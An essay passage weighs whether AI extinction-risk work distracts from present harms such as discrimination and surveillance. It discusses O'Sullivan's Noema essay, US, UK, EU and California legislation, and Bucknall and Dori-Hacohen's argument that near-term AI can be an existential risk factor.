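People are harder to replace than money. If new grants create 100 jobs in AI safety, and 20 of the people who take them would otherwise have been among 200 researchers studying discrimination, that field ends up a tenth smaller than it would have been, even if it loses no grants. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks this is happening. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, he writes that young researchers choose to work on superintelligence rather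 than present harms because that is where the money and prestige are. He gives no figures, but a survey of doctoral students could test the claim.

*What Is AI Safety?* warns that if "safety" means only preventing catastrophe, funders will automatically give research on present harms lower priority, and governments seeking advice on safety will leave out the people who understand those harms. Companies could then talk about safety while resisting effective rules.

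### Legislation

O'Sullivan's main complaint is that rules for future systems are moving ahead while protections for workers and limits on surveillance depend on increasingly inadequate legislation. He is concerned about people such as the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. In his view, "the political energy clusters around future, speculative systems".

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with civil rights, labour and discrimination, but O'Sullivan fairly observes that it placed its strictest obligations on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government. Swoboda and colleagues cite the same order as evidence that warnings of extinction have not drawn attention from present harms, because it also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Donald Trump has since rescinded the order.

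Britain is a better example for O'Sullivan. The government built a taskforce on extreme risks, which is now part of its AI Security Institute. At its international summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk were about catastrophic dangers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than the loss of local habitats. That explains the summit's focus but not the institute's, though a defender could say that Britain already had regulators for privacy and discrimination and nobody monitoring catastrophic risks. O'Sullivan would answer that those older protections no longer work.

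O'Sullivan's third example, the European Union's AI Act, hardly supports his argument. The Act has a section on the risks of the most powerful models, but it also bans practices such as social scoring and regulates AI in hiring, credit and policing. O'Sullivan acknowledges that it tries to deal with present harms.

The evidence from California has changed since Swoboda and colleagues used it. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, and vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from firing people by software alone. Taken alone, those two decisions would support the critics as well as the events of 2024 supported their opponents. But he also signed a law on companion chatbots that autumn, and nothing suggests he would have signed SB 7 without SB 53.

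Müller and Spielkamp offer evidence of the movement's influence in Washington. A fellowship that Coefficient funded placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy. This shows that the movement had access, but the forums covered jobs, elections and privacy as well as doomsday scenarios.

In none of these examples did a bill against a present harm fail because legislators preferred one about extinction. Such a case would be much better evidence of distraction than comparing how many pages a law spends on each kind of harm. The 2025 fight over a federal ban on state AI laws is evidence against distraction, since safety groups and civil rights groups defended both kinds of law together.

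Müller and Spielkamp also make an argument that doesn't depend on any particular law. They think work on present risks and work on future risks could in principle help each other, but not while longtermists multiply small probabilities by enormous future populations, because "one framework is designed to override the other". This objection is fair against a funder who always acts on the result of that multiplication. It is weaker against people who worry about AI because of the danger to those now alive, or who reserve some of their money for causes that other moral views favor.

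### When present harms add to the risk of extinction

The trade-off would matter less if fighting present harms also made extinction less likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that it could. An existential risk factor, a term they take from Toby Ord, is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead to nuclear or biological attacks.

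They trace several routes from existing AI to catastrophe:

- The software that chooses what people see on social media can spread false information and deepen political divisions. Governments and citizens then find it harder to cooperate against a pandemic or climate change, as they did when false claims about vaccines spread during COVID-19.
- AI surveillance could help a repressive government to stay in power indefinitely, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.
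- Rivalry over AI between states could raise the risk of nuclear war. It could also tempt developers to skip safety precautions, and if the habit lasted until they built human-level AI, the result could be disastrous.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present this as a hypothesis and do not estimate how likely any of the routes is. Müller and Spielkamp go further, describing a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't deal with existential threats. They call this about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI, but admit they would need empirical research to show that longtermists neglect such chains. As with Joe Carlsmith's argument about AI, the overall risk depends heavily on how likely each step is.

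A longtermist can accept all these routes and still prefer to work on extinction directly, as 80,000 Hours does when it compares climate change with preventing war. But fighting disinformation would also protect elections and public health now, and someone who counts those benefits might reasonably choose that work instead.

The overlap between reducing present harms and preventing extinction depends on the remedy. Independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and legal liability for developers could help against both biased systems and uncontrollable ones. Removing bias from training data probably does little to prevent extinction, and limiting the computing power used for training does nothing for someone whom an existing program has wrongly refused a loan.

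Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also think an urgent present problem can distract from a distant one. They cite writers who observed that governments preoccupied with COVID-19 neglected climate change and nuclear proliferation, which were less immediate but no less serious. If attention is scarce, both kinds of distraction are possible.

Critics who care about rights may not welcome safety groups as allies against surveillance. If those groups oppose it only because it could lead to a permanent dictatorship, they have no reason to object when a stable democracy uses it against a few thousand migrants at its border.
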